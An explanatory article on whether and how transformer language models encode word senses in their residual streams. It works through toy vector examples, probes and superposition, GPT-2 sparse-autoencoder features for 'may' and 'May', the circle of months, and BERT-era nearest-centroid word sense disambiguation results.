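# Word senses in the residual stream of transformers

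## Word senses, vectors and the residual stream

Almost all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that represents each piece of a text as a vector, or list of numbers. The network's layers update each vector in sequence, and the model uses the result to make a prediction, usually of the next word. Many words have several meanings. For example, "bank" can mean a place for money or the side of a river, and "May" can be a month or a verb. Researchers have asked whether the vectors distinguish these meanings and, if so, in what form.

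### Words with several senses

Linguists call each distinct meaning of a word a sense. The textbook chapter *Word Senses and WordNet* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2020) gives the examples of "mouse" (a small rodent, or a device that moves a cursor) and "bank" (a financial institution, or a sloping mound). The device is named after the animal, so "mouse" is a polyseme, a word form with related meanings. "Bank" is a homonym because present-day speakers see no link between its two meanings. The version of the chapter that forms an appendix to the textbook uses "polysemy" for every kind of sense ambiguity, while other linguists use it only for related meanings.

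Any experiment on word senses needs labels, which come from a sense inventory, a dictionary-like list that fixes which senses each word has. WordNet, a widely used inventory for English, contains about 118,000 nouns, 22,000 adjectives, 11,000 verbs and 4,000 adverbs, according to Singh (2024) in *Natural Language Processing*. Penn reports in *Word sense disambiguation* that 79% of words in WordNet have a single sense, but 84% of word occurrences in the British National Corpus are of words with more than one.

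Sense inventories also differ in how many senses they list. By Penn's figures, ambiguous words average 2.96 senses in WordNet and 3.83 in Longman's dictionary. A model could therefore separate the uses of a word quite consistently and still score badly against a particular dictionary.

### How a transformer builds up a vector

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and that row, the token's embedding, is the starting vector (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The token "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about loans as in one about rivers, so any difference between the two senses has to come from the layers.

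Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which carry information from other positions in the text to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add their output to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The attention part adds its output to the vector, and the MLP takes the sum as its input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. An activation vector is the value of the stream at one position and one layer, for one text.

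Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and the embedding of "bank" is (4, 0). In a sentence about a loan, the attention output is (0, 2) and the MLP output is (0, 1), so the vector after the layer is (4, 3). In a sentence about a river, the outputs are (0, −2) and (0, −1), so the vector is (4, −3). The first number still reflects the word form, and the second now depends on the context. Something similar probably happens in real models, since whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. However, Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do cancel earlier information.

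The MLP handles each position separately, so only attention can bring information from the rest of the sentence to the word "bank". In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 or Llama, attention covers only the current position and the text before it. Given "the bank of the river", the vector at "bank" cannot contain information about "river" at any layer. A masked model such as BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, attends in both directions, so its vector at "bank" can contain that information.

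After the last layer, a step called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A technique called the logit lens applies that step to vectors from earlier layers.

Transformers also rescale vectors, an operation called layer normalization, which complicates the update rule. Modern models rescale the input to each part without changing the running sum, but Ferrando and colleagues note that early transformers normalized the output of each block. BERT has this older design, so the running sum in its residual stream is rescaled repeatedly.

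The other complication is that some recent models have several residual streams, whereas BERT, GPT-2 and Llama each have one. DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4-Flash have four parallel streams with learned mixing between them, according to Sebastian Raschka. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic form of this design, in which each part of a layer takes in one weighted mixture of the streams and adds scaled copies of its output to all of them. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream, according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), and would need reworking for such models.

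### Comparing vectors

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For the toy vectors (4, 3) and (4, −3), it is 16 − 9 = 7. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which are both 5 here, gives the cosine similarity, 0.28. Cosine similarity is −1 for opposite vectors, 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors that point the same way. It ignores length, so (4, 3) and (8, 6) have a similarity of 1. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, or 0.72 for the toy pair. The two uses of "bank" have unrelated meanings, and their similarity is above zero only because they share the 4. A raw similarity score therefore mixes word form with meaning.

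A direction is a fixed line through the space, specified by a vector of length 1. The dot product of an activation vector with this unit vector measures how far the activation vector extends along the line. The loan vector extends 3 along the direction (0, 1) and the river vector extends −3, so this direction separates the senses.

Researchers often train a linear probe to find such directions. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the toy case, the weights (0, 1) and a threshold of 0 are enough.

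In a real model, there is no reason to expect the sense of a word to be stored in one particular number. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. Rotating the toy space clockwise by about 37 degrees turns the two vectors into (5, 0) and (1.4, −4.8) but preserves their lengths and cosine similarity. Projecting them onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) now gives the same 3 and −3 for the two senses. But each individual number has become a mixture of word form and sense, so inspecting the numbers one at a time would be a poor way to find either.

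The residual stream's high dimension can make chance results look meaningful. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and in such spaces two random directions are nearly at right angles. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use this fact to criticize studies that treated right angles between concepts as a discovery. Probes can also mislead. With 768 dimensions, as in the smallest GPT-2, and 200 labelled sentences, a probe can almost always find weights that fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore need to measure a probe's accuracy on sentences outside the training set. Ferrando and colleagues describe a further check, in which researchers train the same probe on randomized data and compare the results.

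### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues had another reason to expect the stream to be hard to read, which is that it has to carry the results of far more neurons than it has dimensions. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the 25 layers below have 100 times as many.

One possibility is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls superposition. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". The features get directions that are almost at right angles, and the slight overlaps cause interference, which means that when one feature is active, others appear to be slightly active too.

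Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case with three features in two dimensions. The directions are 120 degrees apart, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings (the dot products of the combined vector with each direction) are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers the feature strengths exactly. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), which is indistinguishable from an empty input. The scheme works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Word senses look like good candidates, since any one sense of any one word is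 absent from most text.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks could store more features than they had dimensions. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when features were usually active, but began to store more as they became sparse. The researchers wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

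Superposition also means that a linear probe can miss a word sense that the residual stream encodes. Shi and colleagues show that two sparse features can share one dimension in such a way that a nonlinear rule recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each.

### The linear representation idea

Much of this work rests on the linear representation idea, which holds that a network represents features as directions and that the vector for a text is the sum of the directions of its active features, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The best-known example comes from older word embeddings, which gave each word form one vector regardless of context and in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near "queen". How often such arithmetic works depends on the test. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, a popular set of these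 embeddings, reportedly solved 75% of analogies on the early tests and under 30% on a larger one.

The strong version of the idea is that all features are linear directions, and the weak version is that some are. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the strong version is almost certainly false for transformer language models, though directions do approximate some features well. One of the counterexamples that Lee and colleagues list is that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the months of the year, including "May", on a circle.

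In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah examined whether circular features are compatible with linearity and concluded that the definition he and his colleagues had used two years before combined two separate claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense: the vector for two features together is the sum of their vectors, and a more intense feature is the same vector made longer. A circle of months violates the first claim but can satisfy the second, because a model can add a point on the circle to whatever else is in the stream. Olah considers the second property deeper, and most interpretability work needs only that.

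The circle still matters when looking for a single sense. A probe could find the direction from the center of the circle through "May". But if the months are evenly spaced, April and June are each only 30 degrees from May, so they would extend 0.87 as far along that direction as May does. The probe would therefore pick up neighboring months as well as May.

### Polysemy and polysemanticity

Polysemy is often confused with polysemanticity. A word is polysemous if it has several meanings, while a neuron (an individual number inside an MLP) is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites neurons in vision models that respond to both "poetry" and "dice", although this overlap doesn't come from an ambiguous word. Superposition is a common explanation for such neurons, but not the only possible one. Shi and colleagues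 show that a rotation like the one above makes every neuron respond to several features even when the features' directions stay at right angles.

Polysemy and polysemanticity are hard to tell apart in a neuron that responds to "bank" in both of its senses. The neuron has two unrelated triggers if we count meanings, but Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) argue in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that it may have only one, the word form. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, ask whether features that are supposed to have a single meaning can distinguish the meanings of one word.

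### Three claims about senses

The statement that a vector "encodes a sense" can mean at least three things:

- The difference claim: the activation vectors of a word differ between its senses.
- The direction claim: one fixed direction marks a given sense across many texts.
- The storage claim: the model stores a separate vector for each sense.

The claim that a word's vectors differ by sense is the easiest to support, but also the easiest to support with weak evidence. Any two sentences give "bank" two different vectors, so a difference alone doesn't show that sense matters. An experimenter has to show, over many labelled sentences, that vectors from the same sense are reliably closer together than vectors from different senses at the same layer. Even then, the neighboring words or the grammar could explain the result unless the experimenter has matched them.

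To show that a direction represents a word sense, a researcher must fix the direction using some texts and then test it on others with different subjects and phrasing. The researcher must also test it on other words, because a direction that responds to every sentence about finance marks a topic rather than a sense of "bank". The choice of labels can also change the result. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes identified black and white pieces with 62–75% accuracy but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". A probe that does poorly with WordNet's senses might likewise do well if the same uses were divided differently.

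Lee and colleagues separate two questions that such experiments tend to blur: whether a property is linearly readable from a vector, and whether the model uses it to produce its output. Probes test only readability. To show use, researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing the direction (ablation) or copying an activation vector from one run into another (activation patching), and then check that the predictions shift as expected for a change of sense.

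The storage claim is much stronger, and evidence for the other two claims does not establish it. In the toy stream, the loan vector (4, 3) is four units of "the word is bank" plus three units of "the subject is money". The senses differ and a direction marks them, but no vector for "bank, the financial institution" is stored anywhere. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions, does produce a list of vectors, but that list is stored in the autoencoder, not in the transformer.

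Evidence that a model stores sense vectors would have to come from its weights. The embedding matrix has only one row per token, so it can't hold a separate vector for each sense. The MLPs are a more likely place, because each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. A neuron or small group of neurons would come close to a stored sense vector if it was active only for one sense of one word, and if removing it damaged the model's handling of that sense but not of the word's other senses.

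## May the month and may the verb

"May" is the name of a month and also a modal verb that can express permission ("you may go") or possibility ("it may rain"). The month and the verb are homonyms, while the two uses of the verb are related, so the word has both a coarse distinction in meaning and a fine one. But writers always capitalize the month and capitalize the verb mostly at the start of a sentence, so an experiment can find a large difference between the month and the verb that has little to do with meaning.

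### What the capital letter does

GPT-2's vocabulary is case-sensitive, and its tokens usually include the space before a word. It has separate tokens for " may", "may", " May", "May" and " MAY", so in "It may rain in May" the vectors for the two words differ before any layer has run. The uncased version of BERT converts its input to lowercase, so both words start from the same embedding, like the two senses of "bank".

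GPT-2's embeddings already reflect what these tokens usually mean. Neuronpedia is a website with pages on individual features of sparse autoencoders, including a set that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The "layer 0" features in this set apply to the vector that enters the first layer, which is just the token's embedding plus a vector for its position. Each page has labels written by other language models and a list of the output tokens whose scores the feature raises most. Four of the features bear on "may":

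| Feature | Machine-written label, shortened | Output tokens it raises | Share of tokens on which it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, no. 9824 | "may" for possibility or permission | " may", " might", "may", "might", " MAY" | 0.054% |
| Layer 0, no. 21089 | dates in May | " May", "May", " June", " April", " March" | 0.023% |
| Layer 6, no. 4433 | modal verbs | " oneself", " assume", " argue", " speculate" | 0.075% |
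| Layer 6, no. 23490 | dates in May | "nard", "flower", "onna", "fair", "weather" | 0.032% |

The label of feature 9824 describes sentences in which "may" indicates possibility or permission. No attention has run at that point, so the feature can respond only to the token itself, and the label describes what that token usually means. The same is true of feature 21089. According to its Neuronpedia page, the ten tokens it raises most are two versions of "May" and eight other months. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the feature's direction must also resemble the embeddings of those months. A probe could separate "may" from "May" perfectly using only GPT-2's embeddings.

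### When "May" opens the text

In a left-to-right model, "May I come in?" and "May is warm" have identical activation vectors at "May" in every layer. Both texts start with the same token at the same position, so the starting vectors are equal. Attention at that position covers nothing else, so each layer receives the same input and produces the same output in both cases. No probe or sparse autoencoder could distinguish the two senses from these vectors. This holds for a left-to-right model of any size, and for any two texts that match up to and including the ambiguous word, such as "You may go" and "You may be right".

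The model can still distinguish the verb from the month one position later, at " I" or " is", where attention can bring in information from "May" and the vector can encode which sense it had. Researchers who examined only the vector for "May" would miss this. At "May" itself, a model can at most spread its prediction over continuations that suit either sense. To study the sense at the word itself, researchers have to put the clue before it, as in "The exam is in May", or use a masked model.

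### What the layer 6 features track

Six layers have run before a vector enters layer 6 of GPT-2 small (the count starts at 0), so features at this depth can depend on earlier words. Feature 4433 seems to cover modal verbs in general. Its list on Neuronpedia includes verbs that naturally follow "one may" or "one might", such as "assume", "argue" and "speculate", but also fragments like "nikov" that fit no obvious pattern. The two automatic labels differ slightly, as one mentions possibility or potential and the other possibility or necessity. Even if the feature detects modal verbs well, it is a poor candidate for a sense of "may" in particular.

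Feature 23490 seems to represent the capitalized token "May", which can begin a surname as easily as a date, regardless of context, although its label mentions dates in May. The tokens it raises most complete "Maynard", "Mayflower", "Mayfair" and "Mayweather". Further down the list on Neuronpedia are "oral" and "hew", for "Mayoral" and "Mayhew". None of the top ten is a day or a year.

The list isn't conclusive, because nearly all mentions of the month involve the capitalized token. A sparse autoencoder that learned a direction for the month would probably include some of the token's embedding in it, and that part alone could raise "nard" and "flower". The table offers another small hint that feature 23490 hasn't narrowed from the token to the month. A narrower feature should be active less often than the token feature at layer 0, but feature 23490 is active more often (0.032% of tokens against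 0.023%).

A direct test would compare the feature's strength at the ambiguous word in four sentences:

- "The exam is in May."
- "The exam is in may."
- "She asked: May I go?"
- "The prime minister was Theresa May."

A month feature should be active in both exam sentences and inactive in the other two. A token feature should be active wherever the word is capitalized. The two features would be hard to tell apart on ordinary text, because most capitalized uses in the middle of a sentence refer to the month. An automatic labeller given typical examples would label either one "dates in May".

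### A direction from two averages

Difference of means is perhaps the simplest way to build a direction for a contrast like this one. A researcher averages the activation vectors for each of the two groups of sentences and subtracts one average from the other. A new vector's score is its dot product with this difference. The natural threshold is the score of the midpoint of the two averages.

Suppose that a model's vectors have only three numbers, for the word form, the month reading and the capital letter. These values are invented:

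- average for the verb: (1, −1, 0)
- average for the month: (1, 1, 3)
- difference: (0, 2, 3)

The word form cancels because both groups share it. The verb average scores −2 and the month average scores 2 + 9 = 11, so the threshold, halfway between them, is 4.5. A typical "it may rain" scores well below the threshold, and a typical "in May" scores well above it.

The vector for "She asked: May I go?" is (1, −1, 3). The reading contributes −2 and the capital contributes 9, so the total is 7 and the method classifies the verb as a month. It makes the opposite error with "see you in may", where the vector (1, 1, 0) scores only 2. Held-out sentences from ordinary edited text might not expose the problem, because both exceptions would be rare and the accuracy would be close to perfect.

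Including both readings with both spellings, in equal numbers, fixes this. The averages become (1, −1, 1.5) for the verb and (1, 1, 1.5) for the month, the difference is (0, 2, 0) and the threshold is 0. The capitalized verb scores −2 and the lowercase month scores 2, so the method gets both right. Text in capitals is a convenient source of pairs, because "VISITORS MAY ENTER" and "THE SHOP OPENS IN MAY" contain the same GPT-2 token.

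With a left-to-right model, the paired sentences can be too similar. "She asked: May I go?" and "She asked: May or June?" have the same text up to and including "May", so the model produces the same vectors at that word. The sentences need to differ before the word, and in varied ways. If every month sentence had "in" before "May", the method could find a direction for "follows a preposition" rather than for the month sense.

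### The circle of months

The toy example gives the month reading a single axis, but its representation in real models is more complex. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found this by searching for features that need more than one dimension. They used cosine similarity to group the directions learned by sparse autoencoders, then rebuilt activation vectors using only the directions in one group. They plotted the rebuilt vectors along their principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most.

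One of the 1,000 feature groups in layer 7 of GPT-2 contained the months, arranged in calendar order around a circle. The group ranked 28th on a combined score of how hard each group is to split into simpler parts. In Mistral 7B, the circle also included the seasons, with "winter" between December and January. The method drops any text on which none of the group's features is active, so the circle alone is not evidence of how a model handles the verb in "May I go?".

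Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle. They gave three models all 144 questions of the form "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 correctly and Mistral 7B answered 125. GPT-2 answered 10, slightly worse than guessing, although it has the circle too. Evidently, a model can have a neat structure in its residual stream without being able to do much with it. None of Mistral's 19 errors was on a question that started from May. The prompt's opening mentions "calendar math", which may be enough to establish that "May" means the month.

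For the two successful models, the researchers trained a probe to map the vector at the month's position to a point on a circle. With January as month 0, the point for month *m* is

(cos(2π*m*/12), sin(2π*m*/12)).

May is at 120 degrees on the circle, or (−0.5, 0.87), and August is at 210 degrees, or (−0.87, −0.5). In "Four months from May is", they could replace May's point with August's and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. They could then check whether the answer moved from September toward December. They had 144 questions and tried 11 replacement months for each, for a total of 1,584 interventions.

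In the early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the entire vector, though the match was closer for weekdays than for months. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, because by then the model had copied the information to the last position. For weekdays, the researchers also tested the circle that the sparse autoencoder had found. At layer 8 of Mistral, this put the original answer an average of 2.01 points below the replacement answer, compared with 2.58 points for a circle fitted directly to the task. So the circle is not just a product of training a probe on these questions.

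Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months by computing an ordinary sum, rather than by rotating around the circle as might be expected. There is a circle at the position of the month's name, but around layer 18 the model computes the sum at the last position, where May counts as 5 and August as 8. For six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. When the researchers copied this intermediate result into a plain addition problem, the model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (counting cases where it was too high by exactly 100) and never output a month. A circle for the answer became readable only in layers 22 to 25.

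These results complicate the idea of a "month direction" for "May". The vector for a month presumably contains a part that all months share and a position on the circle, and a difference of means between "May" and "may" would mix the two. Averaging over all twelve months would leave the shared part, because twelve evenly spaced points on a circle add up to zero. A researcher could then test that part on other ambiguous months, such as "March" and the verb "march". The circle itself may not be fixed. *Shape Happens* reports that the arrangement of time words depends on the task and the prompt, for example on whether the prompt concerns months or seasons. Adding noise to the part of the space that contained the arrangement made the models' answers worse, while adding noise to a random part had little effect.

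### "May" as an outlier

The closest thing to a direct study of "may" and "May" comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, who wanted to explain why months form a circle at all. Their explanation starts from how often words occur near each other. If *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together and *P*(*i*) is the overall probability of word *i*, they define the association between the two words as

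*M*(*i*, *j*) = (*P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)) / ½(*P*(*i*, *j*) + *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)).

The association between two words is positive when they appear together more often than chance would predict. For months, it depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar, so each row of the table of associations is a shifted copy of the row above. The main patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves, and using one of each as coordinates puts the months on a circle.

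The circle survived even when the researchers removed all information about which months occur together. Enough words, like "ski" and "beach", are tied to the time of year to reconstruct the order of the months. This also explains the problem with "may", since the verb appears in every kind of sentence at every time of year and dilutes the seasonal pattern.

Karkada and colleagues trained context-free word embeddings on a lowercased copy of Wikipedia. "May" was displaced from the circle of months, and they had to leave it out when calculating the circle's plane. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the problem in a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. "May" occurred 19,115 times, and a rough filter classified only 3,129 uses (16.4%) as the month. Keeping only these uses of "may" raised the average cosine similarity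 between the months' measured and predicted positions from 0.90 to 0.96. Since this is an average over twelve months, one badly placed month could account for the whole difference.

Transformers can do better because they process context. In Gemma 2 2B, a left-to-right model, Karkada and colleagues found that "May" alone was out of place on the circle of months at every layer, even with its capital letter. When they put "The month of the year is" before each month, the distortion faded over the layers and "May" moved into place. The capital therefore only partly separates the month from the verb in this model, but the layers can complete the separation when the clue comes first. Without earlier text, attention has no context to add, and the vector stays ambiguous.

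This experiment is incomplete evidence about word senses because its prompts covered only the month. It shows a vector moving toward the calendar reading, but not what happens in "She asked: May I go?". It also relies on plots of a single model. No published experiment seems to compare the month and the verb in matched sentences, although researchers have tested the similar pairs "can" and "will". This may be partly because WordNet has entries for May the month and may the hawthorn but none for the modal verb, so tests based on WordNet leave this pair out.

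### Permission and possibility

Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) study the two senses of the verb more directly in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*. They note that no standard benchmark exists for such senses and assembled their own tests for "may" and "must". They summed the last four layers to get a vector for each modal verb, then averaged these vectors for each sense in one part of the data. They assigned each remaining sentence to the sense whose average had the higher cosine similarity to the vector of its modal verb.

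In one test, the same words followed two different contexts. "The dwarfs may too" expressed permission after a sentence about Snow White living in a castle and the words "the princess assures that". It expressed possibility after a sentence about trolls turning to stone and the words "the wizard worries that". Twenty-five adults had confirmed the intended readings. Another test, called EPOS, used single sentences from European Parliament debates and film subtitles, with automatic and somewhat noisy labels. These are the accuracies for "may", with 0.50 as chance:

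| Model | With context: permission | With context: possibility | EPOS: permission | EPOS: possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (masked) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 (left-to-right) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Pythia 6.9B (left-to-right) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Small GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

When context came before the word, GPT-2 did almost as well as RoBERTa. On EPOS, it labelled nearly every sentence as possibility. Its overall accuracy was 89%, but always answering "possibility" would score 87%, because EPOS has 875 possibility sentences and 134 permission sentences.

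Başar and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of model to the text after the verb, which only a masked model can use. In "this wording may sound a little far-fetched", for example, the helpful words come after "may". The same limitation applies to "May" at the start of a text, and it probably explains a good part of the result. It can't explain all of it, because the small GPT-2, trained on only about 5 million words, has the same limitation and still recognized permission more than twice as often as the full-sized one.

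The researchers also suggest that models fall back on the more common sense when context doesn't help. Results for "must" support this. On EPOS, GPT-2 scored 0.99 on obligation, the more common sense in general English, and 0.08 on inference ("there must be an injury"), although EPOS itself contains more examples of inference. But the method might also give nearly the same answer every time because the two averages are very close together, so that a small difference unrelated to the sentence decides every comparison. Training a linear probe on the same vectors would help show whether the information is missing or the cosine comparison fails to detect it.

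The high scores with context are also hard to interpret, because the introducing verb differs between the senses. "Assures" suits permission and "worries" suits possibility, so the vector at "may" could simply carry traces of those words. When Başar and colleagues removed the opening sentence about the castle or the trolls, GPT-2's accuracy on "may" fell from 0.96 to 0.91. When they instead removed the words with the introducing verb, it fell to 0.85. Both parts of the context contribute, and the introducing verb seems to matter more. Removing both would leave "The dwarfs may too" for either sense, so any model, masked or not, would produce identical vectors.

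## Clusters of word uses in BERT

Başar and colleagues classified uses of "may" by comparing each one with an average vector for each sense. Much of the early evidence that a transformer's activation vectors separate word senses came from the same method. Most of that work was on BERT, a masked model from 2018 that can use context on both sides of a word.

### The map of "die"

*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif et al., 2019) presents a tool that maps the uses of a word. The tool retrieves 1,000 sentences containing the word from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, runs them through the 12-layer BERT-base and collects the word's vector from one layer. It then plots the vectors in two dimensions using UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbors in the full 768 dimensions close together.

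The map for "die" had three well-separated clusters, one for each of three meanings of the word. Within one cluster, position roughly followed the number of people dying in the sentence, a difference that no dictionary would list as separate senses.

A map like this is only suggestive, because UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups and it's easy to pick an attractive example. Coenen and colleagues therefore also measured how well the vectors predict word senses.

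### Nearest-centroid classification

The researchers used labelled sentences to calculate a centroid, or average vector, for each sense of a word. They then assigned each new use of the word to the sense with the closest centroid. They were following a procedure that others had used on ELMo, an earlier language model that is not a transformer.

Suppose three financial uses of "bank" have the vectors (4, 3), (5, 1) and (3, 2), and three river uses have (4, −3), (5, −2) and (3, −1). The centroids are (4, 2) and (4, −2). A new use with the vector (6, 1) has a cosine similarity of 26/27.2 = 0.96 with the financial centroid and 22/27.2 = 0.81 with the river centroid, so the method classifies it as financial. When a word has two senses and the centroids are equally long, as here, the method gives the same answers as a difference of means.

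Coenen and colleagues took their labelled sentences from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked about 226,000 word uses with WordNet senses. They then tested the centroids on a standard benchmark of other texts. The F1 score, here roughly the percentage of correct answers, was 71.1, compared with 70.1 for ELMo and 64.8 for always choosing a word's most common sense. BERT's vectors clearly contain information about senses, but beating such a crude rule by 6.3 points is less impressive than the map of "die".

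The researchers also asked whether sense information occupies a small part of the space. They trained a matrix that projects every vector into fewer dimensions, so that uses with the same sense move closer together and uses with different senses move apart. As a control, they used random matrices of the same size.

| Dimensions after projection | Learned projection | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
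| 768 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| 128 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| 64 | 70.2 | 68.0 |
| 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

The learned projection scored higher than the random projection by 1.6 points at 128 dimensions and 4.3 at 16. This lead suggests that sense information is somewhat concentrated in a subspace, but not that the subspace has a sharp boundary. Coenen and colleagues took the learned projection's score at 128 dimensions as support for a lower-dimensional space of word senses. That score is weaker evidence than the lead, because the random projection also lost little more than a point, as random projections roughly preserve the angles between vectors.

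### Single neighbors instead of averages

In the same year, Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019) skipped the averaging in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* and gave each new use the label of the single most similar training example. On the SensEval-2 benchmark, this scored 76.1% with BERT, 67.6% with ELMo and 65.3% with Flair, which, like ELMo, is not a transformer. Always choosing the most common sense scored 54.8%. They used the large version of BERT and joined the outputs of its last four layers into one long vector, so some of its lead may come from size.

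They also mapped six senses of "bank". Flair's vectors were scattered, ELMo's were slightly separated, and some senses formed distinct clusters only in BERT.

An advantage of this method is that each decision can be traced to one sentence. In one error, BERT matched a "grass bank" with a "river bank", apparently because both sentences were about soldiers. In another pair, both sentences were about companies with a "land bank", which seems to mean a stock of land for building. The dataset labels one of these uses as a financial institution, so the match counted as an error even though BERT was arguably right.

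### Coarse, fine and rare senses

WordNet is a harsh test because its distinctions are so fine. Two of its eight senses for the noun "star" are celestial bodies that differ only in whether they are visible from Earth at night. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2021) introduced CoarseWSD-20, a test whose senses people can easily tell apart. It covers 20 nouns with two to five senses each, such as "crane" (the bird or the machine) and "java" (the island or the programming language). The labels come from Wikipedia links, so a sentence counts as a bird use if "crane" links to the page about the bird.

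With nearest centroids, BERT-large averaged 95.8% accuracy across the 20 words, compared with 66.5% for always choosing the most common sense. For "bank" it made one error in 455 test sentences, although 433 of those used the financial sense. It did worst on "bass" (84.5%) and "club" (85.1%), which were also the hardest for people (90% and 86%).

The method needs very few labels. Three examples per sense were almost enough, and using only 1% of the training sentences lowered the average score from 96.4 to 94.4 when every sense counted equally. The same cut lowered the score for fine-tuning, which adjusts BERT's own weights using the labelled sentences, from 95.1 to 74.2. BERT's vectors must therefore group by sense before any training on senses. A single example per sense was less reliable. In three runs with different examples for "crane", the method misclassified 15%, 0% and 27% of the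 machines as birds.

The method could identify rare senses when it had examples of them. On the rarest sense of each word, BERT-large scored 96.6 with all the training sentences and 91.6 with 1% of them. Standard benchmarks are harder because SemCor has no examples of many senses in the test texts. A sense with no examples has no centroid, so the method can never choose it, whatever BERT's vectors encode.

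On the standard benchmark, BERT-large scored 73.5 with WordNet's fine senses and 82.8 after Loureiro and colleagues merged senses from the same subject area. But merging makes the task easier for any method. The score for always choosing the most common sense rose from 64.8 to 76.2, so BERT's lead shrank from 8.7 points to 6.6. With fine senses, BERT scored 63.2 on verbs and 75.1 on nouns. The verb "run" alone has 41 senses in WordNet, 12 of them for some kind of motion. People often disagree about such cases too, and human annotators agreed with each other only 64% to 80% of the time in the benchmark's three older datasets.

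### Newer models

*How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?* (Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli, 2025) applied nearest-centroid classification to every layer of several models that attend in both directions, including ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3. It used SemCor and a collection of example sentences from the Oxford Dictionary of English, with a fifth of each held back for testing. Unlike BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 learn to detect replaced ones.

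| Model | SemCor, layer 1 | SemCor, best layer | SemCor, layer 12 | Oxford, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (cased) | 41.8 | 69.7 (layer 10) | 68.1 | 88.1 (layer 11) |
| RoBERTa | 49.1 | 69.7 (layer 10) | 65.6 | 87.7 (layer 11) |
| ELECTRA | 48.2 | 70.2 (layer 9) | 67.0 | 86.6 (layer 5) |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 49.0 | 71.1 (layers 7 and 8) | 55.2 | 90.5 (layer 7) |

At their best layers, the newer models barely improved on BERT. The choice of layer mattered much more, at least for DeBERTa-v3, which scored about 16 points lower on SemCor at its last layer than at its best. These scores are not directly comparable with the 71.1 from 2019, because Teglia and colleagues left out words with only one sense and senses with fewer than five examples.

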